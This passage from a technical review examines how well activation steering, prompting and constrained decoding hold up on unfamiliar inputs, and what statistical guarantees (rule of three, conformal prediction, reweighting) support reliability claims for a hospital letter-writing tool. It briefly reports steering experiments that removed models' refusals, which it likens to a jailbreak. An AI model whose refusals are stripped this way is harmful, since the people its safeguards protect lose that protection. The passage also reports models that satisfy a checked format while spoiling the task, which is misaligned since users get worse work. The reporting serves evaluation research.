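This is the most discouraging result for steering, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers averaged over nine behaviours, which could hide a few successes, since Tan and colleagues had found that some behaviours can be steered well and others not at all. The new questions also differed from the old ones in content and format, so it's unclear which change caused the poor result.

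Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Their test suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on two Gemma 2 models using 15 measures. The models had to answer an ordinary question while bringing in a given concept, such as the sea. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the question and fluency, and the overall score combines these ratings as *AxBench* does.

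The table gives the gain in that score over the unsteered model, for English and averaged across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The last two columns give the gain retention.

| Method | How it works | English gain (2B model) | Gain in other languages (2B) | Gain retention (2B) | Gain retention (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | adds an instruction written by another model | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
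| LoRA | fine-tunes a small set of added parameters | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | learned vector, with a strength that varies by token | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | learned change to a few directions in the activations | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HyperSteer | a second network writes the vector | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| DiffMean | plain average difference, as in CAA | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
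| FLAS | a second network computes the change in activations | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its gain. Among the activation methods whose English gain was large enough to report a ratio, A-PSR kept the largest share of its gain and FLAS the smallest.

A-PSR kept a smaller share of its gain than prompting did, but it started with a larger gain, so it still gained slightly more in the other languages. On the 9B model, it gained more than prompting in both settings. A-PSR learns to imitate the effect of a prompt, which may be why it transfers about as well as prompting does.

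A-PSR's drawback is its side effects. In English, it lowered the smaller model's relevance score by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, including losses in knowledge and mathematics, and concluded that no activation method beat prompting without causing more side effects. To check that this didn't depend on weighting all eleven equally, they tried a million random weightings. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them, and in about 90% when the weights favoured only a few of the side effects.

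The component scores also show how methods failed in other languages. DiffMean brought in the concept about as well as it did in English, with a gain of 0.31 in both cases, but the text got worse. Its loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and its loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. This pattern was the more common one. Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods, including four prompting and fine-tuning baselines, and relevance fell further than in English for 11 of them. FLAS failed differently, since its gain on the concept dropped by more than half.

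These figures warrant some caution. DiffMean's retention almost doubled from the small model to the larger one, so a ratio from one model is a poor guide to the ratio for another. The instructions also required the model to include the concept even where it didn't fit, so the task itself caused some loss of relevance. The judge may also be less accurate in Korean than in English. Yang and colleagues cite a small check from AxBench, in which the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the correlation was only 0.58.

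### Side effects on other behaviour

Steering for one property can change others that seem unrelated. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, used five steering methods to reduce hallucination, bias or refusals in three small open models, and then measured what else had changed across 18 datasets. They call these other behaviours "out-of-distribution", meaning that the steering didn't target them, not that the inputs were unfamiliar.

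For each method, they summarised the side effects as

√(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Squaring prevents improvements in one behaviour from cancelling damage in another. Reasoning hardly changed, but social behaviours, such as agreeing too readily with the user, got worse by as much as 76%. Steering against hallucination also changed how often the models agreed with political statements, moving one model up to 28% to the left and another up to 25% to the right.

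The refusal experiments removed refusals, which amounts to a jailbreak, so their results are not typical of helpful control. The political result is more relevant. The same kind of intervention had opposite side effects in different models, so a hospital couldn't rely on earlier side-effect tests after its vendor changed the model.

Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which applies the vector only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference. This usually reduced side effects without weakening the steering. It worked badly for bias because the test prompts were so similar to the ordinary prompts used for calibration that the steering switched on too often. The condition is a small classifier and, like any classifier, can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

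### Why the steering studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the tests are side by side.

| Study | What changed after building the vector | What the model had to do | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | added instructions for or against the behaviour | choose between two answers | slope of preference against strength | order of behaviours mostly kept, average effect weaker |
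| Braun and colleagues | only the questions, from the same datasets | choose between two answers | share of questions moved the wrong way | 29–43% |
| Hao and colleagues | content and format of the questions | write an answer | behaviour × coherence | no clear effect |
| Yang and colleagues | language of the questions | write an answer | share of the overall gain kept | 43–100% on the 2B model |

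A small shift in logits counts as success in the first study but might not register in the third, where it would have to change what the model writes. Unlike the first two studies, the third and fourth also penalise damage to the text. DiffMean, for example, would look almost perfectly stable on the concept score alone, but it loses half its gain on the overall score.

Tan, Braun, Hao and their colleagues all tested plain averages of activation differences, whereas the methods that did best in SteerScope had learned their changes through training. The earlier results may therefore not apply to those methods. The discouraging results for simple vectors are still useful, because these vectors are the easiest to make and a hospital with few examples might try them first.

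### Prompting

In prompting, either the request or the text it applies to can change. The main instruction-following benchmarks test changes in the request.

The best-known test of instruction following is IFEval, which has 541 prompts with 25 kinds of requirement that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words. By 2025 even some small models scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models too narrowly on those 25 kinds (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). Their benchmark, IFBench, adds 58 new requirements, such as writing two statements for every question, to 300 unpublished prompts from real users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

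Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that models overfit to the familiar requirements. That is probably true, but they also chose the new requirements to be challenging, so part of the drop may come from difficulty. Another of their experiments better separates difficulty from unfamiliarity. They trained a model on requests such as "at most N sentences", with N between 20 and 40, and tested it with N between 1 and 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

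Training on more kinds of requirements also helped. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model write answers, checked them with a program, and rewarded the ones that met the requirements. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Models trained this way tend to put the requirement ahead of the task, for example by spoiling a tiramisu recipe to avoid repeating a word. Similarly, when the NYU physicians tuned their prompt for readability, the letters lost content.

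Newer models do much better on IFBench, though unevenly. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the research institute that built the benchmark, reported these scores:

| Model | IFBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku | 54.3–58.6 |

Grok 4.3 has since topped the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%, so even the best model listed fails about one time in six. General ability predicts these scores poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index of overall capability but far behind it on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that training models for coding and tool use rarely makes them better at following complex instructions.

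IFBench is also becoming a weaker test of how models handle unfamiliar requests. It has been public since July 2025, along with 29 extra requirements for training, so some developers may have trained their models on similar material.

### The same request in other words

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested small changes to IFEval prompts. They wrote nine variants of each prompt. Three reworded it, three added an unrelated requirement, and three changed a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passed a set only if it succeeded on the original and all nine variants. GPT-5, the best of 46 models, passed 95.9% of the original prompts but 78.4% of the sets. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%.

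Most of GPT-5's 17.5-point drop comes from the stricter count rather than the changes in wording. If a model succeeded on 95.9% of all prompts and its failures were independent, it would get ten out of ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures clustered in the same cases.

Pairs of prompts give a better estimate of the effect of rewording. GPT-5 succeeded on both the original and the reworded prompt in 93.3% of pairs, so its success rate on the reworded prompts was at least 93.3%. A single rewording therefore lowered its success rate by at most 2.6 points on average. The stricter count is still the right one for a product whose users all write their own instructions and expect every version to work.

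The developers of the hospital's tool, by contrast, write the instruction once and freeze it. For them, the most relevant result is that adding requirements did more harm than rewording. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of cases. When the three variants each added a requirement instead, it passed all four versions in 86.5%. If a ward asks for one more line in the prompt, even one about layout, the developers should run the tests again.

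Dong and colleagues also found that the small Qwen3-4B became more reliable than Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in the study, when it wrote several answers and kept one that passed a check. This method depends on a good check. A program can count words reliably, but no simple program can determine whether a warning has kept its meaning.

Both benchmarks share that limitation because they test requirements that code can verify. *LIFT* (2026) notes that MOSAIC, another recent benchmark, also covers only format, style and structure, not whether the answer includes particular content. *LIFT* adds tests of content and of requirements that apply to only part of an answer.

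At the hospital, the instruction will stay fixed while the document changes. Neither IFEval nor IFBench tests this. The closest evidence here is from SteerScope, which changed the language of the questions while the target concept stayed the same. Prompting kept 95% to 100% of its gain, but the models were small and the task had little in common with rewriting a letter.

### Constrained decoding

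Constrained decoding works differently, because it doesn't depend on the model having learned the rule. Suppose the hospital's tool has to fill in a field for how many times a day the patient should take a medicine, and the format allows only the digits 1 to 4. At that point the model gives these probabilities:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
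| "twice" | 0.70 | no | 0 |
| "2" | 0.15 | yes | 0.50 |
| "1" | 0.10 | yes | 0.33 |
| "4" | 0.05 | yes | 0.17 |

The decoder sets the forbidden token to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.30, so that they add up to one again.

Constrained decoding returns a valid digit whatever the letter says. At every step, the decoder keeps only tokens from which the model can still reach a valid output, and it lets the model stop only when the output is complete. Every finished output is therefore valid. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it also holds for letters from an unfamiliar ward or in an unfamiliar language.

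A decoding system can guarantee that output follows a required format only if the output finishes and the software enforces the whole rule. A length limit, for example, can cut the output off in the middle of a list. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tests enforcement with 10,000 real schemas, which are formal descriptions of the fields and values that a document in the JSON data format may contain. It compares six decoding systems, including those of OpenAI and Google's Gemini, on speed, the types of rule they can handle and the quality of the output. The benchmark exposed gaps in existing systems, so the guarantee should be understood to cover only the schemas that a particular system fully supports.

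The argument does not show that the content is correct. In the example, the model clearly favoured "twice", but after masking it writes "1" or "4" half the time. If the original letter never gave a frequency, the decoder would force the model to invent one, unless the schema has a value for "not stated". Letters from different wards are likely to leave out different information.

Masking can also distort the model's choices in a less obvious way. Suppose the only valid outputs are "stop warfarin" and "continue warfarin". Without masking, the model would begin with "stop" 60% of the time, but it would usually write "stop smoking" and would write "warfarin" next in only 10% of those cases. It would begin with "continue" 40% of the time and write "warfarin" next in 90% of those cases.

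| Output | Probability without masking | Share of the valid outputs | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop warfarin" | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
| "continue warfarin" | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

Without masking, the model's valid outputs are nearly always instructions to continue the medicine. With masking, more of its outputs are instructions to stop. The decoder allows the first word of either instruction, so it doesn't change the probabilities of those first words. Once the model has generated "stop", the decoder allows only "warfarin" next.

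To keep the model's own preferences among valid outputs, the decoder would have to choose each token t, after the text s so far, in proportion to

p(t | s) × V(s, t)

where V(s, t) is the probability that the model, left alone, would go on to finish with a valid output. FUDGE uses a product of the same form, with a classifier's estimate as the second factor. Ordinary masking replaces V with 1 if a valid ending is possible and 0 if it isn't, however unlikely that ending may be. The distortion is probably worse on unfamiliar inputs, where the model is less inclined to use the required format in the first place.

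*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites 2024 work by Park and colleagues that found this distortion in practice, where outputs were valid in form but worse in meaning. It also cites a finding by Tam and colleagues that strict formats can weaken a model's reasoning. It therefore scores the accuracy of the values separately from the format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) makes the same separation for small models and adds that results depend on the model, prompt, decoding software, schema and validation together. The hospital's operating conditions should therefore name all five.

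### What is guaranteed and what is only measured

| Method | Guaranteed on any input | Measured on changed inputs | Not covered by these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | nothing | from no clear effect to nearly all of the gain kept, on open models | current frontier models |
| Prompting | nothing | at least 95% of the gain kept in four other languages on small models, and up to 83% success on IFBench | a fixed instruction applied to new kinds of document, on frontier models |
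| Constrained decoding | the formal rule, if the output finishes and the software supports the rule | no effect of changed inputs on accuracy reported here | accuracy of the content when inputs change, on frontier models |

The largest model in these activation steering studies had 70 billion parameters. This gap in the evidence may last because companies that sell access to closed models rarely let customers change the activations. A hospital that wants to use steering will probably have to run an open model itself and do its own tests. For prompting, the IFBench scores are fairly recent, but the newest model tested with reworded instructions is GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

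The hospital can still use the one real guarantee if its records already hold a reliable list of each patient's medicines. A program can turn that list into a rule that prevents the decoder from finishing a letter until every name has appeared. The hospital would then not have to estimate how often letters include every name, because the software would ensure it. But a letter that tells a patient to stop taking warfarin also contains the word "warfarin", so clinicians would still need to check what the letter says about each medicine.

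## How much testing does a reliability claim need, and how far does it carry?

Suppose reviewers check n letters, drawn at random from those the hospital's tool will process, and find no failures. The true failure rate f may still be above zero. A tool that fails on one letter in 200, for example, has a 61% chance of getting through 100 letters without a failure. In general, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on f is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

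(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300 letters without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The hospital's hypothetical claim, that fewer than one letter in a thousand fails, would need about 3,000 letters without a failure. That is more than half a month's output at NYU, and clinicians would have to compare every letter with its original.

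One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so the hospital would then need 4,700 or 6,300 letters. It also has to fix the number of letters before it starts testing, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding letters until the result looks good.

To pass reliably, the tool has to be much better than the claim. A tool that fails on one letter in 2,000 satisfies the claim, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 letters without a failure. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, the chance is 74%. If the reviewers catch only half of the failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles, so the correction for evaluator error matters here too.

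### Repeated outputs from the same letter

Having the tool rewrite each of 30 letters ten times saves the work of collecting more letters, but the 300 outputs are not 300 independent tests. If the tool misreads an abbreviation in one letter, it will probably misread it in most of that letter's ten versions. If it reads all 30 letters correctly, the extra versions reveal little about how it would handle a new letter.

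Survey statisticians have a rough formula for this. With r outputs per letter and a correlation ρ between failures on the same letter, n outputs are worth about

n / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 outputs are worth 55 and the bound is 5.5% instead of 1%. If each letter either always fails or never does, ρ is 1, the outputs are worth 30 and the bound is 10%. A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, so the safe choice is to count letters. Repeats are still useful for finding letters on which the tool fails only sometimes.

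The same thing can happen between letters. Three hundred letters by one doctor, or on one template, share the features that cause failures, so they provide less evidence than 300 letters from the whole ward.

### Inputs that nobody tested

The rule of three covers only the kinds of letter in the test. Suppose 5% of the letters in real use are of a kind that the test left out, such as letters with the medicines in an attached table. The tool could fail on all of them. If the other 95% have a failure rate of at most 1%, the worst case is

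0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%

So the bound rises from 1% to about 6%. Testing ten times as many letters of the familiar kind only lowers it to 5.1%, and no amount of such testing gets it below 5%.

Testing sixty letters of the missing kind would help far more. If none fails, the failure rate for that kind is at most 5%, and the overall bound falls to about 1.2%. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. But the hospital has to know that this kind of letter exists, and it may find out only after something has gone wrong.

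### Which values can a request reach?

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, use similar counting to examine whether the model can produce the requested values at all, a more basic question than how often a control method succeeds. They borrow two ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines.

The reachable set contains every attribute value that the model can produce from one starting prompt, given some request. The controllable set contains the values that it can produce from every starting prompt. Since nobody can test every starting prompt, Cheng and colleagues instead accept values that the model can reach from at least a share 1 − α of them.

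To estimate a reachable set, they divide the attribute's scale into N bins. They then send the model randomly chosen requests and count a bin as reachable if the output lands in it with probability at least p. The chance that m outputs all miss such a bin is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance that they miss any of the N bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ_R, the first theorem requires

m ≥ log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p)

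and m must also be at least N. With one bin, p = 0.01 and δ_R = 0.05, this gives 299, which is the rule of three again.

The second theorem gives the number of starting prompts, k. If fewer than 90% of starting prompts can reach a value, the chance that k random ones all reach it is below 0.9ᵏ. To keep the measure of wrongly included values below ε, except with probability δ_C, the theorem requires

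k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ, because all k reachable sets have to be right.

With N = 10 bins, p = 0.05, α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and an overall confidence of 95%, giving half of the allowed 5% to δ_C makes k = log(0.05 × 0.025) / log(0.9) = 63.4, so the test needs 64 starting prompts. Using the other half sets δ_R to about 0.0004, which makes m = log(0.0004 / 10) / log(0.95) = 197.4. Each starting prompt therefore needs 198 generations, for a total of about 12,700. With 100 bins, each prompt would need 243 generations.

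The method suits attributes that software can measure, because a program can score 12,700 outputs overnight and clinicians could not read that many. A faulty scorer would undermine the method.

The first theorem is somewhat cautious. In one check on Gemma3-4B, it required 104 outputs when about 40 would have been enough. The estimated controllable set, however, can be too large, because the second theorem's proof assumes each estimated reachable set is exact, while the first theorem guarantees only that the estimate leaves nothing out. For example, when p is 0.05, a bin that receives 3% of outputs counts as unreachable, but at least one of 198 generations will fall in it 99.8% of the time. The method is therefore better at showing that a model cannot reach some value than at certifying that it can.

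### The formality experiment

Cheng and colleagues tried this on formality, with the settings above. They asked three small models for a story with a random formality between 0 and 100%, and a neural classifier scored the result. If the score was off, an automatic reply gave the model the requested score and the score it had produced, for up to five turns. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote the conversation openings used as starting prompts.

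Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models could reach the whole range of formality within five turns, and all of them tended to produce formal text. With five examples, two of them could reach the whole range. For formality and two other tasks, the table shows the share of the range that each model could reach from at least 90% of starting prompts, with five examples and five turns.

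| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | not all | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length, from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number, as requested | not all | 100% | not all |

A model's result on one task poorly predicts its result on another. Qwen did best on formality and worst on word length, where it tended to fall back on stock sentences about cats and foxes. Gemma could reach every level of formality, but it could not produce both even and odd numbers from enough of the starting prompts.

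Across Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality range grew with model size. But even the largest model, given no examples, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking a level at random.

A model that can reach every value may still not produce the one requested. For example, a model that wrote at a random level of formality every time would have a perfect controllable set. Cheng and colleagues found something close to this in two image generators, which could produce every level of colour saturation but showed a correlation below 0.1 between the requested and actual levels. For a hospital that always asks for grade 6, the error on that request matters more than the size of the set. Qwen's median error on formality, when it was given examples, was 0.09, which is fairly good. It often achieved this by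 copying the example closest to the requested level and changing a few words.

The guarantee applies only to the chosen requests, scorer and starting prompts. Cheng and colleagues write, "Guarantees do not transfer to new choices of these variables." A model controllable from Mistral's conversation openings may not be controllable from discharge letters. To find out, a hospital would have to run all 12,700 generations again on its own letters.

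### Choosing a prompt with a guarantee

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to choose which prompt to deploy. Developers usually pick the one with the best average score on a validation set. That average can hide rare but terrible outputs, and the top prompt may have scored best by luck, as Marchenko and Somov found with their 36 prompts.

The method works in four steps.

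1. Collect a validation set at random from the inputs that the model will meet in use.
2. Run every candidate prompt on it and give each output a loss between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score.
3. For each prompt, calculate an upper bound on the risk. The risk can be the average loss, the loss at a chosen percentile, or a measure of how unevenly the losses fall on different users.
4. Keep the prompts whose bound is below a limit set in advance, and choose among them on other grounds, such as helpfulness.

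With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt that passes the test has a true failure rate below the limit. Each extra prompt is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck, so the standard remedy divides δ by the number of prompts. For 20 prompts with no failures, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to 6/n, so a 1% claim needs 600 letters instead of 300. The added burden is small because all 20 prompts can use the same letters, although reviewers have to check 20 versions of each.

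The choice of formula also affects the result. The Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the average loss. It works for any loss between 0 and 1, but after 300 letters without a failure it gives 7.1%, while the rule of three gives 1%. Zollo and colleagues found a newer bound, Hoeffding–Bentkus, to be tighter in a test on computer code.

In their main experiment, they tested 20 chatbot prompts on 3,500 user queries. To pass, a prompt had to keep the toxicity score below 0.05 in at least 92.5% of replies, with 95% confidence. On new queries from the same source, the prompt with the most helpful replies broke this limit, while the most helpful prompt among those that had passed stayed within it. The two prompts were nearly the same, and their wording gave no obvious sign of which was safer. One told the chatbot to give accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the other told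 it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. The chatbot, Flan-T5-XXL, is an old and weak model, but the statistical method doesn't depend on the model.

If a tool is validated on letters from general medicine and is then used in surgery, the reliability bound from that validation no longer applies.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for a system that returns a set of possible answers. Suppose the tool has to work out from a letter how often a patient should take a medicine, choosing from a fixed list. When it is unsure, it may return two or three answers for the nurse to check. The hospital wants the set to include the right answer 90% of the time.

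The tool starts with 99 letters whose right answers are known. It scores each letter as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the tool returns every answer to a new letter to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

For n letters and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 letters and α = 0.1, that is position 90.

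The guarantee holds if the 99 old letters and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint probability. The new letter's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This requires no assumptions about the model's quality, but a bad model has to return long lists to reach 90%.

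The 90% is an average over letters. If a tenth of them come from surgery, coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer) could be 54% in surgery and 94% elsewhere.

The same procedure can set the threshold for an alarm. The hospital takes letters known to contain errors, computes a measure of the model's uncertainty for each, and sets the threshold so that the alarm would catch 90% of them. This is closer to what a letter-writing tool needs, but it requires a supply of letters with known errors. If 2% of letters contain errors, clinicians have to read about 5,000 to find 99 of them.

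### Reweighting for a known change in the mix

When the new letters differ from the old ones in a known way, the hospital may be able to reuse its old test results. Suppose it has checked 1,000 letters and found that the tool fails more often on those that list many medicines. In a new ward, such letters are five times as common.

| Kind of letter | Letters checked | Failures | Share of old letters | Share in new ward | Weight |
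|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few medicines | 900 | 9 | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Many medicines | 100 | 8 | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The weight for each kind of letter is its share in the new ward divided by its old share. The old failure rate was 17 in 1,000, or 1.7%. Weighting each failure gives an expected rate in the new ward of (9 × 0.56 + 8 × 5) / 1,000 = 4.5%, without checking any new letters.

The price is precision. Half of the estimate now rests on only 100 letters. The effective sample size measures this loss:

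n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 360, so the 1,000 old letters give an estimate about as precise as 360 letters from the new ward would. If 99% of the new ward's letters listed many medicines, the effective sample size would be 102, because almost the whole estimate would come from the 100 old letters that list many medicines.

Zollo and colleagues handle a shift by rejection sampling, which uses even fewer cases. They keep each old case with probability w/b, where w is its weight and b is at least the largest weight, and treat the kept cases as if they came from the new source. On average they keep n/b cases, which in this example is 1,000 / 5 = 200.

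Reweighting relies on two assumptions. The first is that a given letter has the same chance of failure in both wards, so that only the mix has changed. The standard classification lists this as covariate shift. If surgeons' letters with many medicines are harder than physicians' letters with many medicines, the 4.5% estimate is too low. The second assumption, called overlap, is that every kind of letter in the new ward also occurs among the old ones. A kind that never occurred would need an infinite weight, and the hospital would have the same problem as with the 5% that nobody tested.

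Real letters differ in more ways than the number of medicines, so developers usually estimate the weights with a classifier that predicts whether a letter is old or new. If there are equal numbers of each, a letter with a predicted 80% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the classifier is very accurate, the old and new letters overlap little and the old results are less useful. If it can always tell them apart, there is no overlap and the old results can't be reused.

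Zollo and colleagues tested their version on a severe shift. They had 40,000 scored replies to ordinary chatbot queries and about 39,000 unscored queries from people trying to provoke harmful replies. They wanted an upper bound on the median toxicity of replies to the second group. Ignoring the shift gave a bound of 0.00078, which failed because the true median was slightly higher, at 0.00083. The reweighted bound of 0.01541 held, but it was almost 19 times the true median. The median is also an undemanding target, because a chatbot can have a very low median toxicity and still give dangerous replies to a tenth of its users.

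### Conformal prediction on unfamiliar subjects

Conformal prediction can use the same weights. Each old score counts in proportion to its weight, and the threshold is the score at which the running total of weights, from the lowest score up, reaches 90%. The new letter also has a weight, but its score is unknown, so the method treats the score as infinite. If the letter is very unlike the old ones, its weight can exceed 10% of the total. The threshold then becomes infinite, so the tool returns every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't narrow the choice.

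Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to avoid this. They convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, train a classifier on those numbers to tell old prompts from new ones, and turn its output into weights. They replace the new prompt's weight, which may be enormous, with the largest weight among the old prompts.

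That keeps the sets small but weakens the guarantee. Coverage is now at least 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two settings. Measuring the gap would require correct answers from the new setting, and the method is meant for cases where none are available.

Lin and colleagues also show how the method becomes more cautious as the effective sample size, n_eff, falls. The share of the total weight assigned to infinity lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1). For a 90% target, the tool must therefore return every answer if n_eff is below 9, may have to if it is between 9 and 81, and never has to if it is above 81.

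One study tested a new method on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects in MMLU, a standard benchmark. It calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 open models. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had some pairs with coverage (the share of questions whose prediction set contains the correct answer) well below 90%, and several models fell short on more than half of their pairs. The new method raised the median coverage for all 16 models and made severe shortfalls rarer, though it did not eliminate them. Its prediction sets were modestly larger.

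Larger sets always raise coverage, so it matters which pairs got them. Coverage rose most on the pairs where ordinary conformal prediction did worst, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the method adapts to the shift. It probably does to some extent, but a pair with 70% coverage also has more room to improve than one with 95%. A comparison with ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter target, chosen to give sets of the same average size, would be more convincing. The models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are also several generations old, and a choice among six answers is much easier to score than a generated letter.

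### New mixtures of familiar groups

Often the hospital knows its wards but not how many letters will come from each. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, deal with this case. A classifier estimates the share λ_k of new inputs that belongs to each group k, and the threshold is the smallest q for which

the sum over all groups of λ_k × m_k(q) / (n_k + 1) is at least 1 − α

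where n_k is the number of calibration cases in group k and m_k(q) is the number of those with scores up to q. Suppose that medicine and surgery each have 99 calibration letters, and that at q = 0.8 the threshold covers 95 of the medical ones and 75 of the surgical ones. If 80% of new letters are medical, expected coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 91%, and 0.8 is high enough. If only half are medical, it is 85% and the threshold has to rise.

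The guarantee doesn't need a perfect classifier. In a version that averages the classifier's output over a whole batch, the guarantee holds if the estimated shares are right on average for each mixture that may occur. But all the groups must already be in the calibration data, so the method can handle a busy month in surgery but not a new hospital.

Most of the evidence comes from images. Wang and colleagues made 100 random mixtures of 26 groups of pictures and aimed for 95% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short on some mixtures, while their methods stayed close to the target on all 100. Preparing for the worst group also met the target, but gave far more coverage than necessary.

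In their one language test, Wang and colleagues set an alarm for false answers by LLaMA-3-8B, using 100 mixtures of trivia questions and school mathematics problems. Both the ordinary method and the new one caught about the intended share of false answers on average, but the ordinary method's share varied much more from one mixture to another. This result is encouraging, though they don't prove a guarantee for the version they tested, which had no group labels and weighted old questions by their similarity to the new one. Trivia and mathematics are also much easier to tell apart than two hospital wards.

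### When only the settings change

A guarantee can fail even if the inputs stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed two settings that operators often adjust after testing. They changed quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which here rescales the probabilities the model gives to possible answers.

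Changing the temperature can make a calibrated tool err even when the model itself stays the same. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the tool returns any answer with a probability of at least 0.35, so it returns both. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.69 and 0.31. The tool now returns only the first answer, and if the second was right, it has made an error it would not have made before.

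The audit covered eight small models, four benchmarks and 12 combinations of three precision levels and four temperatures. In the main test, the models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%. The table shows average coverage over the eight models for three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 |
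|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, coverage stayed within a few points of the target on average. On MMLU-Pro, where the target was 90%, coverage fell to little more than 50% in the worst case. Pooling calibration data from all 12 combinations raised coverage there only to 68.6%.

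The size of the damage is hard to predict. With models kept at 4-bit precision and results averaged over the four temperatures, worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 ranged from 22% for one model to 89% for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantisation can each cause the problem alone, but their averages don't quite show this, because the calibration settings still varied in both. Low temperature was clearly the more dangerous condition.

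They also tested a simple remedy, calibrating separately for each combination and using the highest of the 12 thresholds. This restored the target coverage almost everywhere but made the sets larger, and it protects only against the combinations included in the calibration.

A change of settings is still one of the easier shifts to recover from, because the hospital can rerun its old test letters. It already has the answer key for multiple-choice questions, but clinicians have to check rewritten letters again because the new settings produce new text.

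### What each guarantee needs to know

| Guarantee | Shift it survives | What it needs from the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three, and Prompt Risk Control or conformal prediction without weights | none | a random sample of inputs, with people or a reliable evaluator checking the results |
| GenCtrl | none | thousands of new generations and a scorer that still works |
| Reweighting with correct weights | a new mix of inputs | unlabelled inputs that overlap with the old ones, and the same chance of failure for the same input |
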